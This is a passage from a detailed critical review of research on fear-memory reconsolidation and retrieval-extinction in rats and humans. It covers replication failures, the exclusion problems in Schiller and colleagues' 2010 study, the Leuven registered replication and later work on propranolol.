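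Monfils and her colleagues measured the phosphorylation of GluR1, the attachment of a phosphate group that helps keep these receptors at the synapse. Phosphorylation rose after a single tone, and a second tone an hour later reversed the rise. In *The timing of multiple retrieval events can alter GluR1 phosphorylation*, Jarome, Kwapis and colleagues also varied when the second reminder came, and found that the interval could change both phosphorylation and whether the memory needed new protein to survive.

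Roger Clem and Richard Huganir extended this work to mice in 2010. They found that fear conditioning temporarily increased the number of calcium-permeable AMPA receptors in the lateral amygdala. Extinction after a reminder removed these receptors, and the fear did not return. It did not produce this lasting loss of fear in mice with a mutation that prevents phosphorylation at one site on GluR1. Clem and Huganir described the result as erasure of the fear memory.

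Removing calcium-permeable receptors could not by itself erase an established fear, because these receptors disappear anyway. *Group I mGluR-dependent depotentiation in the lateral amygdala* reports that they were nearly absent before fear conditioning, more common 12 hours after it and back to their original level at 48 hours, whereas the fear itself can last for life. The review *AMPA Receptors in Synaptic Plasticity, Memory Function, and Brain Diseases* describes a more promising sequence. As the memory consolidates, stable calcium-impermeable receptors replace the calcium-permeable ones, and retrieval reverses the exchange. If extinction then removes the calcium-permeable receptors before the stable ones have replaced them, the synapse ends up weaker than it was before the reminder, which would literally overwrite the memory.

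There are two problems with using this sequence as proof. First, in the same depotentiation study, weakening synapses that fear conditioning had strengthened did not change their sensitivity to a drug that blocks calcium-permeable receptors. A learned increase in strength can thus be reversed without removing those receptors. Second, neurons also withdraw AMPA receptors during ordinary extinction. *Disruption of AMPA receptor endocytosis impairs the extinction* reports that a peptide that blocks this withdrawal impairs extinction but does not affect the learning or expression of fear. The peptide imitates part of GluR2, so it probably acts on a different population of receptors from the one Clem and Huganir studied. Even so, weaker synapses after retrieval-extinction could mean that ordinary extinction had worked unusually well.

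### Young animals

Even without a reminder, extinction seems to have a more lasting effect in very young animals than in adults. In juvenile rodents, extinguished fear does not return after a shock or a change of chamber. In *Perineuronal Nets Protect Fear Memories from Erasure*, Gogolla, Caroni and colleagues (2009) linked this age difference to perineuronal nets, mesh-like structures of protein and sugar chains that form around some neurons. In the mouse amygdala, the nets appear during the first weeks of life, at about the age when fear starts to survive extinction.

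To test whether the nets were responsible, the team injected adult mice with chondroitinase ABC, an enzyme that breaks down the nets. When these mice later learned a fear and went through extinction, the fear did not come back. Adult mice that lack a protein needed to assemble the nets show the same juvenile pattern, so the result is probably not a side effect of the enzyme.

The experiment suggests that an adult brain can be put into a state in which extinction alone has a permanent effect. But the mice received the enzyme before they learned the fear, as The Scientist's *Brain proteins make fears last* also notes, and it affected only fears acquired afterwards. The nets may therefore control how an animal first stores a fear, whereas retrieval-extinction is supposed to change an association that an adult has already stored with its nets intact. As in the retrieval-extinction experiments,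 the evidence for erasure is that fear failed to return, which might happen simply because young animals form extinction memories that depend less on place.

### Attempts to repeat the result

A year after the original paper, *Effects of recent exposure to a conditioned stimulus on extinction* (Chan, Leung and colleagues, 2010) reported six experiments on rats with the opposite outcome. A single reminder tone before extinction increased both renewal and reinstatement. The increase disappeared when the rats heard the tone in one chamber and went through extinction in another.

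Chan and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that the reminder might teach a rat that the chamber determines what the tone means, in which case fear returns when the rat leaves the chamber. Or it might teach the rat only that tones occur there, and learning that the tone is safe would then be less tied to the chamber. The second is that the reminder can either help the rat tell the conditioning and extinction sessions apart or lead it to treat them as alike. Fear should return more readily if the rat tells them apart. Either explanation could account for both laboratories' results, but neither lets us predict which result a new experiment will get.

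*Extinction after fear memory reactivation fails to eliminate renewal in rats* tested several reminders. A day after conditioning, each rat received the tone alone, the shock alone, both together, or only exposure to the conditioning chamber. Extinction followed an hour later, with 45 tones in total for most groups. Renewal persisted. In the extinction chamber, the rats reminded with both tone and shock froze more than the other groups, which did not differ from one another.

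Differences in procedure could explain these failures. Luyten and Beckers (2017), in *A preregistered, direct replication attempt of the retrieval-extinction effect*, tried to rule this out by copying three of the original experiments as closely as they could. They found no evidence that a reminder reduced spontaneous recovery, renewal or reinstatement. Rats in the ordinary extinction groups behaved much as they had in 2009, so there was a return of fear for the reminder to prevent. Luyten and Beckers concluded that the original paper may have overestimated the effect.

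This is the most damaging failure, because registration prevents researchers from choosing an analysis after seeing the data, and a close copy leaves few differences that could explain the result. But it does not show that the effect never occurs, and Monfils's own laboratory has found it again in the experiment by Auchter and colleagues mentioned above. They used rats from lines bred to extinguish fear well, poorly or at random. After exclusions, 41 rats had a one-hour gap and 43 did not, which is several times the usual group size. The next day the rats received two shocks, and a day later those that had had the gap feared the tone less than the others did. The researchers had planned to average fear over three test tones, but they analysed only the first because the effect of the treatments differed across the three. That choice is defensible, since averaging can hide a return of fear,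 but they made it after seeing the data.

Another experiment from the same laboratory makes the word "erasure" hard to defend. Shumake and Monfils (2015), in *Assessing Fear Following Retrieval + Extinction*, measured both freezing and how much the tone interrupted rats' licking of sugar water, since frightened rats stop licking. Retrieval-extinction reduced the return of freezing after new shocks, but not the interruption of licking. Some fear of the tone had evidently survived, at least in a form that measuring freezing did not detect.

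The wider literature is also divided. Urcelay's *Memory destabilization is critical for the success of the reactivation–extinction procedure* lists ten successful reports and seven failures, from studies of fear and drug cues in animals and people. This count is weak evidence for either side, because laboratories often do not publish failures and the successful studies varied in what they measured.

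### A reminder after extinction

If a reminder works by allowing extinction to change the original memory, it has to come before extinction. The order matters much less on the enhanced-extinction account, because a rat that hears a few tones and, after a break, many more has two different experiences of safety, as it would if the many tones came first.

The rat study *Retrieval and Reconsolidation Accounts of Fear Extinction* compared these orders. Three days after conditioning, 13 rats heard three tones, spent ten minutes in their home cages and then heard another 50. Another 15 heard the 50 tones first and the three tones ten minutes later. Twelve heard all 53 in a single session. The experimenters used three tones as the reminder because their rats usually froze only 40–50% of the time during the first tone, but 70–90% during the second and third.

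Fear returned after 21 days in the rats that had heard all 53 tones together, but not in either group with a break. The result replicates Monfils's main finding but undermines the usual explanation of it, because a reminder after extinction worked too. *Memory retrieval before or after extinction reduces recovery of fear* reports the same for adolescent rats. A reminder ten minutes before extinction lowered their fear even in the extinction chamber, where an ordinary extinction memory should already keep fear low. In another experiment, with 12 to 14 rats per group, the reminder reduced renewal whether the rats heard it in the conditioning or the extinction chamber. Chan's explanations do not easily account for that result.

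A second experiment in *Retrieval and Reconsolidation Accounts of Fear Extinction* supports the reconsolidation account, though. A drug that blocks reconsolidation typically leaves fear intact for the first few hours and reduces it only by the next day, as the memory fails to become stable again. If retrieval-extinction works in the same way, rats should still be afraid soon after it. The experimenters tested some rats 3 hours and 15 minutes after extinction and others after 24 hours. At the early test, every extinction procedure had reduced fear except the one that began with the reminder.

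Better extinction does not easily explain why a rat would be more afraid than after ordinary extinction at three hours, but less afraid at three weeks. The researchers concluded that both kinds of process can make extinction last. They may be right, but the three-hour test needs repeating, because the argument for a separate reconsolidation process in these rats depends heavily on it.

The timing of extinction trials can also affect how much fear returns, even when the reminder stays the same. Auchter, Cormack and colleagues (2017), in *Reconsolidation-Extinction Interactions in Fear Memory Attenuation*, found that fear returned less after shocks if the intervals between extinction tones had varied randomly than if they had been fixed. This supports the idea that variety strengthens extinction, but it does not provide a general explanation of how spacing works. LeVasseur, Cilley and colleagues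 (2025), in *The effects of spaced versus massed extinction training on extinction retention*, compared rats given the same number of extinction trials over different numbers of days. They write that the effects of such differences in method are still poorly understood.

### Blocking destabilisation

In *The role of prediction error and memory destabilization in extinction of cued-fear*, Cahill, Wood and colleagues (2018) tested whether retrieval-extinction still works when the memory should be unable to destabilise. They trained rats to fear a 60-second clicking sound. Before the reminder, they infused the amygdala with SCH-23390, which blocks one type of dopamine receptor and at this dose had prevented destabilisation in earlier work. Extinction followed an hour later. The next day they gave every rat one new pairing of click and shock, and the day after that they measured how much fear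 it had relearned.

If retrieval-extinction depends on destabilisation, the reminder should have reduced relearning only in the rats without the drug. Instead, those rats relearned about the same amount of fear with or without a reminder, and among the rats given the drug, those that had the reminder froze less. A second drug, which blocks a receptor also needed for destabilisation, produced a similar pattern, but it was not statistically significant.

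These results count against destabilisation, but less strongly than they might seem to. The standard effect did not appear in the undrugged rats, so the experiment could not test whether the drug abolishes it. The evidence is a benefit in one drugged group of about eight rats, and the drug did not significantly change the effect of the reminder (*p* = 0.08). The drug may have improved extinction through a separate mechanism.

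Their other method was behavioural. Many researchers think that a reminder destabilises a memory only if it produces a prediction error, so Cahill and colleagues gave some rats a reminder that ended in the expected shock. In the first version, the rats received three pairings before the reminder. With a learning rate of 0.3, the Rescorla–Wagner rule puts the association at 0.66 after three pairings, so a fourth shock would still produce an error of 0.34. The experimenters saw this problem and repeated the experiment with seven pairings, after which the error in this example would be only 0.08.

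In both versions, rats given a shocked reminder later relearned less fear than rats given no reminder. In the second version, rats given an ordinary, unshocked reminder also relearned less fear, and this effect was clearer than in the first. This is also awkward for the reconsolidation account, because stronger memories are supposed to be harder to destabilise, yet the ordinary reminder had its clearest effect after the most training.

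A reminder that includes a shock is also a problem for a simple spacing account, because it is not an extinction trial. It might still help by making the harmless clicks that follow more surprising. It might also teach the rat that one shock does not mean more will come, which would slow relearning after a single new pairing without changing the original association. However, *Extinction after fear memory reactivation fails to eliminate renewal in rats* found more fear after a reminder with tone and shock, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Cahill and colleagues also relied on relearning, which is a weak test of erasure.

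### Did the reminder destabilise the memory?

The usual reply to the failures is that the procedures differed in ways that decide whether a reminder destabilises a memory. They certainly differed.

| Experiment | Memory's age | Reminder and gap | Extinction after the gap | Result for an unshocked reminder without a drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monfils and colleagues | 1 day | 1 tone; 10 minutes or 1 hour | 18 tones | Fear did not return |
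| Auchter and colleagues | 1 day | 1 tone; 1 hour | 18 tones | Less reinstatement |
| *Retrieval and Reconsolidation Accounts of Fear Extinction* | 3 days | 3 tones; 10 minutes | 50 tones | No spontaneous recovery |
| *Extinction after fear memory reactivation fails to eliminate renewal in rats* | 1 day | 1 tone; 1 hour | 44 tones | Renewal persisted |
| Cahill and colleagues | 1 day | 1 click sound; 1 hour | 17 to 19 click sounds | Clearly slower relearning in one of three experiments |

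None of these differences consistently separates the studies that replicated the effect from those that did not. The study that differed most from the original in the age of the memory and the number of reminder tones replicated it, while Luyten and Beckers followed the original closely and did not. An unmeasured factor, such as the strain of rat or the noise in the building, could always have mattered, but invoking one makes the hypothesis as hard to test as it was in the drug experiments.

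Urcelay and his co-authors made the reply testable by checking for destabilisation separately. They used fear of a chamber because they could vary the reminder by changing how long the rat spent there. Three days after conditioning, rats returned to the chamber for one, four or five minutes and then received either midazolam, a sedative that can block reconsolidation, or salt water. The drug reduced fear the next day if the reminder had lasted four or five minutes, but had no effect after one minute or without a reminder. By this measure, only the longer reminders destabilised the memory.

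They then replaced the drug with extinction and kept the total time in the chamber at 15 minutes. Rats given a one-minute reminder, a half-hour break and 14 minutes of extinction regained their fear within a week, but rats given a four-minute reminder and 11 minutes of extinction did not. When a six-hour gap followed the four-minute reminder, extinction had its ordinary effect and fear returned a week later. The longer reminder also slowed relearning in a separate experiment that compared the groups directly.

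The match between the drug and extinction results is the best behavioural support for the reconsolidation account, although the groups were small (about six to eight rats) and the rats feared a place rather than a tone. The enhanced-extinction account can explain part of this match. Four minutes in a harmless chamber produce more extinction than one minute, so the two reminders differed in more than whether they destabilised the memory. This difference does not explain why the benefit vanished with a six-hour gap between reminder and extinction.

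The same idea might explain work on older memories. In *A novelty-retrieval-extinction paradigm leads to persistent attenuation of remote fear memories*, mice with a month-old fear memory spent five minutes in an unfamiliar open arena two hours before the reminder and extinction. Their fear did not return in tests of spontaneous recovery, renewal or reinstatement. Novelty may help destabilise an old memory, but it may also improve whatever the animal learns next, and without a separate check we cannot tell which effect explains the result.

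Freezing during the reminder does not show whether the memory has destabilised. The review *Neurochemical and molecular mechanisms underlying the retrieval-extinction effect* describes a drug that stopped rats from showing their fear at the reminder without preventing destabilisation. A memory can therefore destabilise without the rat freezing, and Urcelay's rats froze about equally during reminders that made the memory vulnerable and reminders that did not.

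An amnesic drug is a better check, but it has to work in the same laboratory and with the same reminder. In Luyten's later experiments on tone fear, four drugs given after a reminder all failed to cause amnesia, which makes her failed replication harder to interpret. Perhaps reminders do not destabilise tone fear under her laboratory's conditions, in which case retrieval-extinction should fail there too. Or both effects may be weaker than the original reports suggested.

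A decisive experiment would give rats from one batch the same reminder, then give some an amnesic drug and others extinction training. If the drug caused amnesia but the reminder did not make extinction last, defenders of the reconsolidation account could no longer say that the memory had failed to destabilise. Before the reminder, further groups would receive a drug that blocks destabilisation. This should abolish both the amnesia and the benefit to extinction if the reconsolidation account is right, but only the amnesia if the enhanced-extinction account is right.

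## A reminder before extinction in people

The human version of retrieval-extinction appeared in January 2010, a few months after the rat experiments, and Monfils and LeDoux were among its authors. The result interested clinicians as well as memory researchers because any therapist could give a patient a brief reminder and wait ten minutes. A decade later, a group in Leuven, Belgium, repeated the experiment with nearly three times as many people and found serious problems with the original report.

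### Coloured squares and a ten-minute break

In *Preventing the return of fear in humans using reconsolidation update mechanisms*, Schiller, Monfils and colleagues (2010) showed volunteers yellow and blue squares on a screen for four seconds at a time. One colour, the CS+, ended with a mild shock to the wrist on 6 of its 16 appearances, while the other, the CS−, never did. The volunteers chose a shock level that they found uncomfortable but not painful. The experimenters asked them to work out how the squares and the shocks were related.

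Extinction followed the next day. Twenty people first saw the CS+ once without a shock, watched a television programme for ten minutes, and then began extinction. Another 23 saw the same reminder six hours before extinction, so a reconsolidation window should have closed before extinction began. The remaining 22 had no reminder and saw the CS+ 11 times during extinction instead of 10, so every group saw it 11 times in total. On the third day, everyone saw the squares again without shocks.

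The experimenters measured how much each square raised skin conductance, scaled this to the person's usual response to the shock, and subtracted the CS− response from the CS+ response. They defined spontaneous recovery as this difference on the first trial of day three minus the same difference on the last trial of extinction. Each person's score therefore depends on only four responses, two to each square.

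Fear returned in the people who had no reminder and in those reminded six hours before extinction, but not in those reminded ten minutes before. The statistical evidence for this result is weaker than it looks. The rise in fear was significant in two groups (*t* = 2.69 and 2.66) and not in the third (*t* = 0.28), but this difference in significance does not establish that the groups differ. Schiller and colleagues did report a significant interaction between group and time, but the two times were the first and second halves of the day-three session, not the end of extinction and the start of the test.

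About a year later, the experimenters traced 23 of the 65 participants and analysed the data of 19. Eight had been in the ten-minute group, and 11 came from the two groups whose fear had returned. After four shocks without any squares, fear of the CS+ returned in the 11 but not in the eight. The claim that the effect lasts at least a year is based on this comparison, but the difference between the groups was significant only on a one-tailed test (*t* = 1.75), which counts only a difference in the predicted direction. Significance on an ordinary two-tailed test would have required a *t* of about 2.11.

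A second experiment tested whether the effect was specific to the cue in the reminder. Eighteen people learned that two of three squares could end in a shock. The next day they saw one of those two as a reminder, along with the safe square, and ten minutes later they went through extinction with all three. A day after that, they received four shocks. Fear of the square left out of the reminder returned (*t* = 2.16), but fear of the one used as a reminder did not (*t* = 0.22).

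This design is better in one respect, because each person serves as their own control. A reminder that merely made people calmer or more attentive should have affected both squares. But the design does not rule out the enhanced-extinction account, because only the reminded square had a ten-minute gap between its first and second appearances without a shock.

Schiller and colleagues acknowledged that a purely behavioural experiment provides no direct evidence of reconsolidation. They also raised a problem familiar from the rat work, that the first trial of ordinary extinction ought to act as a reminder too. They suggested that either the delay or the separation of the first trial from the rest might matter, and left the question of which to later experiments.

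### Mixed results from other laboratories

Many groups then tried variations of the procedure. *No persistent attenuation of fear memories in humans* (Chalkia, Schroyens and colleagues, 2020) lists twelve successes and ten failures. Two of the successes came from the original laboratory. A success from another laboratory, *Updating Fearful Memories with Extinction Training during Reconsolidation*, used unpleasant sounds instead of shocks and compared cues that had been used as reminders with cues that had not, in the same people.

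Golkar, Bellander and colleagues (2012), in *Are fear memories erasable?*, ran two experiments that resembled Schiller's second one. Their participants learned to fear two cues, saw one of them again ten minutes before extinction, and had a reinstatement test the next day. The first experiment used cues that people easily learn to fear, and the second used neutral ones. The reminder did not prevent fear from returning in either experiment.

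Some of the positive reports include brain scans. In *Disruption of Memory Reconsolidation Erases a Fear Memory Trace*, an 18-month follow-up, researchers retested 20 of 22 people who had received a reminder either ten minutes or six hours before extinction. Amygdala activity on the third day of the original experiment predicted how much fear returned 18 months later. But the researchers measured the return of fear while again pairing the cue with shocks, so the score mixes surviving fear with new learning. Chalkia and colleagues also point out that the imaging studies they reviewed had between 19 and 45 participants after considerable exclusions.

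In *Harnessing reconsolidation to weaken fear and appetitive memories*, Kredlow, Unger and Otto (2016) pooled the experiments then available. Appetitive memories are memories of rewards such as food or drugs. According to Chalkia and colleagues, the results depended on both the species and the type of memory.

| | Fear memories | Appetitive memories |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | No significant benefit of a reminder | Large and significant benefit |
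| People | Small to moderate benefit | Few studies, with inconsistent results |

In the pooled human studies, people given a reminder before extinction showed on average about half a standard deviation less spontaneous recovery of fear than those given no reminder (*g* = 0.53). The reconsolidation hypothesis does not predict that the procedure should reduce fear in people but not in rats, the species with the strongest evidence for reconsolidation of fear.

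The estimate of 0.53 came from only three studies. Schiller's, at *g* = 0.73, was the only one in which the reminder prevented spontaneous recovery. Another, by Shira Meir Drexler and colleagues, was counted as showing a benefit of 0.59, although they had reported none. Their two groups responded about equally on the test day, but the groups had ended extinction at slightly different levels, and subtracting those levels made the control group appear to recover more.

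Kredlow and her co-authors also found that smaller studies tended to report larger effects, as one would expect if laboratories mostly publish significant results. With 20 people in each group, a difference has to reach about 0.64 standard deviations to be significant, but with 62 in each group, 0.36 is enough. If only significant results are published, the small studies will show large effects even when the true effect is small or zero. Kredlow's team applied a standard correction for publication bias and found that no adjustment was needed, but such corrections are unreliable with so few studies.

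Some attempts were never published. In their *Cortex* editorial *The three R's of scientific integrity*, McIntosh and Chambers (2020) report learning through peer review of several attempts that researchers had abandoned because they had to exclude too many participants.

As with the rats, the usual reply to the failures was that the procedures differed. Some laboratories had added bursts of loud noise to measure startle, for example, and others had asked participants on every trial whether they expected a shock. Either change might make people think about the task differently. Chalkia and colleagues argue that it makes little sense to search for such boundary conditions until another laboratory has followed the original procedure closely and shown that it works.

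### The Leuven replication

Chalkia and her co-authors submitted their plan to *Cortex* in November 2016 as a registered report. In this format, a journal reviews the methods before the researchers collect data and commits to publishing the results whatever they are. They kept the ten-minute and no-reminder groups and dropped the six-hour group. With 62 people in each group, they had a 90% chance of detecting the pooled benefit of 0.53 on a one-tailed test.

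Within a month, the study had a problem with exclusions. Like Schiller's group, the Leuven team planned to exclude people who did not learn the fear or did not lose it during extinction, since neither could show whether extinguished fear returns. According to the 2010 paper, Schiller's group excluded 6 of 71 people, or about 8%. When the Leuven team applied the published criteria to its first 35 participants, it would have had to exclude about three-quarters of them.

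The team stopped testing and asked for the original data, which arrived five months later. Schiller then told the journal that the six exclusions covered only people who had completed all three days. The experimenters had excluded many more, about half of everyone enrolled, through what she called "a judgment call after day 1 or 2 data became available". She and Elizabeth Phelps, the senior author, tried to find rules that would reproduce those judgements. Their closest attempt, a list of 11 conditions, fitted 93% of cases. *Cortex* accepted the list as a substitute for the published criteria, and testing resumed.

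The Leuven team tested 246 people and kept 124. They excluded 82 for failing to learn the fear, 15 for failing to extinguish it, 2 for medical reasons, and 23 for missed sessions, technical faults and similar problems. Most of the failures to learn were probably due to the training schedule, because many people do not learn which square is dangerous when fewer than four in ten of its appearances end in a shock.

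Both groups learned the fear and lost it during extinction. On the last extinction trial, the difference between responses to the CS+ and the CS− was 0.01 in each group. The next day it had risen by 0.21, to 0.22, in the people who had received the reminder and by 0.16, to 0.17, in those who had not. This recovery was slightly greater with the reminder, the opposite of the expected effect, but the difference between groups was not significant (*p* = 0.35, *d* = 0.17). After four shocks, reinstatement was 0.22 with the reminder and 0.21 without it. A second way of processing the skin conductance data produced the same result.

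This result is more informative than a typical null result. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published averages and spreads, runs from a benefit of about 0.06 to a harm of about 0.16. The data are therefore compatible with a benefit of at most about a fifth of a standard deviation, much less than the 0.53 from the meta-analysis or the 0.73 from the original. Even if we accept the 2010 estimate as published and combine the two experiments, weighted by precision, the benefit is only about 0.05.

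A defender of the effect could point to differences in procedure. The Leuven participants kept their electrodes on during the break and were told that no shock would come then, whereas the 2010 participants had their electrodes off. Telling people just after a reminder that they are safe might change how they interpret the reminder. But if such a small detail can abolish the effect, the effect would be of little use in a clinic.

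Another possible defence is that the reminder works only in people who learn quickly from little information, whom the original exclusions would have selected. But the Leuven team used the same training schedule and similar exclusions, so its sample should have contained the same kind of people.

### The exclusions in the original experiment

Schiller and her co-authors corrected their paper in a 2018 addendum. They had enrolled 126 people in the first experiment, not 71, and had analysed 65. In the second experiment they had excluded 52 of 70. The addendum lists criteria that describe the final sample, but the experimenters had instead selected it by judging the skin conductance recordings by eye while collecting and analysing the data. Three people in the final sample did not meet the listed criteria, and nine of those excluded did.

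Chalkia, Van Oudenhove and Beckers (2020) then re-analysed the original data. Their article has the same title as the paper it examines, *Preventing the return of fear in humans using reconsolidation update mechanisms*, followed by the words "A verification report". They repeated the main analyses of the first experiment with four different samples:

- everyone who met the criteria in the 2010 paper
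- everyone who met the criteria in the 2018 addendum
- everyone, with no exclusions
- the people whom the experimenters had actually selected

According to McIntosh and Chambers, only the last sample gave results resembling the published ones. Even in that sample, reinstatement did not differ significantly between the groups. The re-analysis also failed to reproduce the second experiment's key statistic from the available data, which lacked some of the excluded participants. The one-page *Corrigendum to "Preventing the return of fear in humans"* (2021) is also relevant to anyone relying on these results.

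Exclusions could have biased the first experiment even if the experimenters made them after day one or two, before anyone knew whose fear would return on day three. In an invented example, the reminder has no effect and each group has ten people. All learn the fear equally well and have stopped responding by the last extinction trial. Five people in each group lose their fear slowly during extinction, and it returns by 0.30 the next day. The other five lose it almost at once, and it does not return. Average recovery is therefore 0.15 in both groups.

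The experimenter now looks through the recordings from day two and drops four of the slow people from the reminder group because they seem not to have extinguished properly. The experimenter also drops four of the quick people from the other group because they hardly responded to the square at all and may have forgotten it.

| Group | Recovery before exclusions | People dropped | People left | Recovery after exclusions |
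|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | 0.15 | 4 slow | 1 slow, 5 quick | 0.05 |
| No reminder | 0.15 | 4 quick | 5 slow, 1 quick | 0.25 |

The reminder now appears to prevent most of the recovery. Each reason for dropping people sounds sensible, and the experimenter has seen no data from day three. The groups match on how well they learned the fear and on the last trial of extinction, which are the checks the 2010 paper reports. The difference arises because the experimenter dropped people for different reasons in each group. Dropping four slow people from both groups would have given 0.05 in each, and dropping four quick people from both would have given 0.25.

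Even an experimenter acting in good faith who expects the reminder to work may find a messy recording more suspicious in one group than in the other. The main protections are to write down the rule for judging recordings beforehand or to have someone judge them without knowing who received the reminder.

### The original authors' response

Schiller and her colleagues acknowledged the misreporting, shared their data and posted most of it publicly. McIntosh and Chambers credit them with integrity for doing so. Schiller, LeDoux and Phelps answered the re-analysis in a 2020 preprint. *Cortex* does not routinely publish such replies. Its editors set out this policy in *Is 'right-of-reply' right for science?* (Chambers, McIntosh and Della Sala, 2021), arguing that replies seldom receive rigorous peer review and too often serve to protect reputations. The editorial does not mention this dispute.

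Part of the original authors' position is easy to defend. A person who never learned the fear cannot show whether a reminder prevents its return, and the Leuven team excluded 97 people on similar grounds. Skin conductance recordings are also noisy enough that fixed rules will sometimes keep a person any expert would exclude. But the reported benefit appeared only with the experimenters' own selection of participants, which no written rule fully reproduces.

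McIntosh and Chambers conclude that the 2010 study should no longer count as evidence for the effect in people. That seems right for the first experiment and for the one-year follow-up, which used the same participants and required more judgements of the same kind. The second experiment compared two squares in the same people, so uneven exclusions between groups could not have affected it. But it kept only 18 of 70 people, which leaves much scope for selection, because an experimenter can also favour people who show a particular pattern across the two squares. McIntosh and Chambers add that these problems do not count against other laboratories' studies.

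### Testing after thirty minutes, six hours and a day

The most informative recent positive result comes from a Beijing group, with Schiller as a co-author. In *Dissociable memory modulation mechanisms facilitate fear amnesia at different timescales*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked how soon after extinction the benefit of a reminder appears. A change that depends on reconsolidation should take hours to show. In all three studies, the experimenters gave participants four shocks just before the test.

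In the first study, 30 people received a reminder ten minutes before extinction and 27 did not. When the experimenters tested them only half an hour after extinction, fear returned in the people without a reminder but not in those with one. The difference was barely significant (*p* = 0.048).

The second study used the two-cue design. In it, 79 people learned to fear two squares and received a reminder of only one. The experimenters tested separate groups at three delays.

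| Delay after extinction | People | Reminded square | Unreminded square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 27 | Fear did not return | Fear did not return |
| 6 hours | 26 | Fear returned | Fear returned |
| 24 hours | 26 | Fear did not return | Fear returned |

Ni and colleagues think two processes are involved. The early one affects both squares and wears off by six hours. They compare it to the suppression of unwanted memories, partly because people who rated themselves as better at controlling their thoughts showed less return of fear at 30 minutes but not at the later delays. The late process affects only the reminded square, as they would expect if the reminder had opened that memory to change.

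A third study, with 75 people, tested whether the early effect depends on the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a frontal brain region involved in deliberate control. During the ten-minute break, the experimenters applied magnetic pulses that temporarily disrupt brain activity, either over this region or over the top of the head as a control. An hour after extinction, fear had returned in every group except the one that received both the reminder and the control stimulation.

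Even if the early effect is real, the associations had not been erased, because fear of both squares was back at six hours. An experimenter who tested only at half an hour would have seen no return of fear and might have concluded that the memory was gone.

The result at 24 hours is more relevant to reconsolidation. It repeats the finding of Schiller's second experiment with 26 people, and the difference between the two squares was large (*t* = 4.11). The contrast with the six-hour result also resembles the delayed effect of drugs that block reconsolidation and the similar delay in the rats tested about three hours after a reminder and extinction.

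### What the reviewers doubted

The journal *eLife* published the reviewers' comments and the authors' answers alongside the paper by Ni and colleagues. One concern was again the exclusion of participants. In the first study, the experimenters dropped eight people because their skin conductance barely responded, all from the group without a reminder. In the second, they dropped 37 for the same reason, 19 from the 30-minute group, 13 from the 24-hour group and only 5 from the six-hour group.

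The authors explained that they had assigned treatments by day, so everyone tested on a given day followed the same procedure. They suspected that a lack of central heating on some dates reduced sweating. If so, the experimenters did not select people to suit the hypothesis, but the groups may have differed in other ways that depended on the day. The third study is less open to this criticism, because each of its four groups lost three or four people. The comparison between two squares at 24 hours is also fairly safe, because a cold room would affect a person's responses to both.

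Another objection is that the recovery score depends on the difference between the responses to the two squares, so it can stay at zero even when the response to the CS+ rises. Suppose that a person responds at 0.3 to both squares at the end of extinction, and that the response to the CS+ rises to 0.6 after the four shocks. If the response to the safe square, the CS−, is still 0.3, recovery is 0.3. But if the shocks have made the person jumpy about every square and the response to the CS− is also 0.6, recovery is zero, even though the response to the CS+ has doubled.

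When the authors checked, they found that responses to the CS− had changed by different amounts in the three groups of the second study, with larger rises at shorter delays. This weakens the claim that at 30 minutes the reminder prevented the return of fear to both squares. The authors replied that skin conductance fluctuates for many reasons and that researchers need the CS− as a baseline. They also found no such difference between the groups in the first and third studies. The objection does not explain the 24-hour result, because the experimenters compared both feared squares with the same safe one.

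The reviewers were also unconvinced by the theory. One wrote that nothing in the data connected the short-term effect with a change in memory, and that a single process might produce both the early and the late effects. Another compared the six-hour result to the Kamin effect, a temporary dip in animals' recall at intermediate delays after training. On that view, people tested at six hours may have been briefly unable to retrieve the extinction memory. Both reviewers asked why a ten-minute gap after the first trial should matter. The authors answered that their study did not set out to explain this, and they do not know why some laboratories find the long-term effect and others do not.

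The 24-hour result is therefore a fairly clean positive finding, but Golkar and colleagues had two negative findings using much the same comparison. The 24-hour result would be a good candidate for a registered replication, since the Leuven study tested only the version with separate groups.

### No standard test

The disputes about exclusions and recovery scores arise partly because the field defines its main test loosely. In a 2026 review of spontaneous recovery in people, Anderson and colleagues found no common framework for running the test. Among the brain-imaging studies alone, the number of test trials ranged from 4 to 120 and the delay after extinction from four hours to a month. A delay of about 24 hours was the most common across the literature and may produce the strongest recovery. Nearly all the studies tested some manipulation of their own, and they differed so much in purpose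 and method that Anderson and colleagues decided against calculating a pooled effect.

With this much freedom, two laboratories can follow the same general procedure and still disagree about whether fear returned. The conventional test at 24 hours is also a poor measure of lasting change, because a treatment that only delayed the return of fear by a few days would look like erasure.

Studies of people with existing fears have given little reason for optimism. Chalkia and colleagues cite three studies, one of anxious people and two of people with phobias, in which adding a reminder worked no better than ordinary extinction or exposure. They also cite one by Michael Telch and colleagues that found a benefit. Anderson and colleagues observe that non-drug methods that looked promising in the laboratory have been slow to reach clinical trials. That caution is justified for retrieval-extinction,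 because the best-powered experiment found no benefit in healthy volunteers with a day-old fear of a coloured square, and a phobia that someone has had for decades should be harder to change.

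## Propranolol after a reminder in people

Some researchers tried to avoid drugs by using retrieval-extinction, while others looked for a drug that people could safely take after a reminder. Anisomycin is toxic to humans (Marinos, Simioni and Ashbaugh, 2022, *Verbal manipulations of learning expectancy do not enhance reconsolidation*), so researchers usually use propranolol, a beta-blocker that doctors prescribe for high blood pressure. Propranolol affects protein synthesis only indirectly and does not fully block it.

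Propranolol blocks receptors for noradrenaline, which the brain releases during emotional events and which helps store memories of them. According to *Interfering With Contextual Fear Memories by Post-reactivation Administration of Propranolol in Mice*, noradrenaline normally activates CREB, a protein that switches on genes. With the receptors blocked, neurons should make fewer of the proteins that a destabilised memory needs to become stable again. Beta-blockers that act mainly outside the brain do not have the same effect on memory, so propranolol probably does not affect memory by slowing the heart. Nobody has observed these steps in a person, and the evidence in rats is mixed. Propranolol reduced fear when researchers infused it into the amygdala after a reminder, but Luyten's laboratory found no effect when it injected the drug into the body.

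### The startle response disappears

Kindt, Soeter and Vervliet (2009), in *Beyond extinction*, tested 60 people in Amsterdam over three days. On the first day, the participants saw two pictures of spiders, eight times each, and learned that one (the CS+) predicted an electric shock and the other (the CS−) did not. A loud burst of noise during each picture made them blink, and electrodes near the eye measured how strongly. The experimenters measured fear as the difference in blink strength between the CS+ and the CS−. The participants also rated how strongly they expected a shock.

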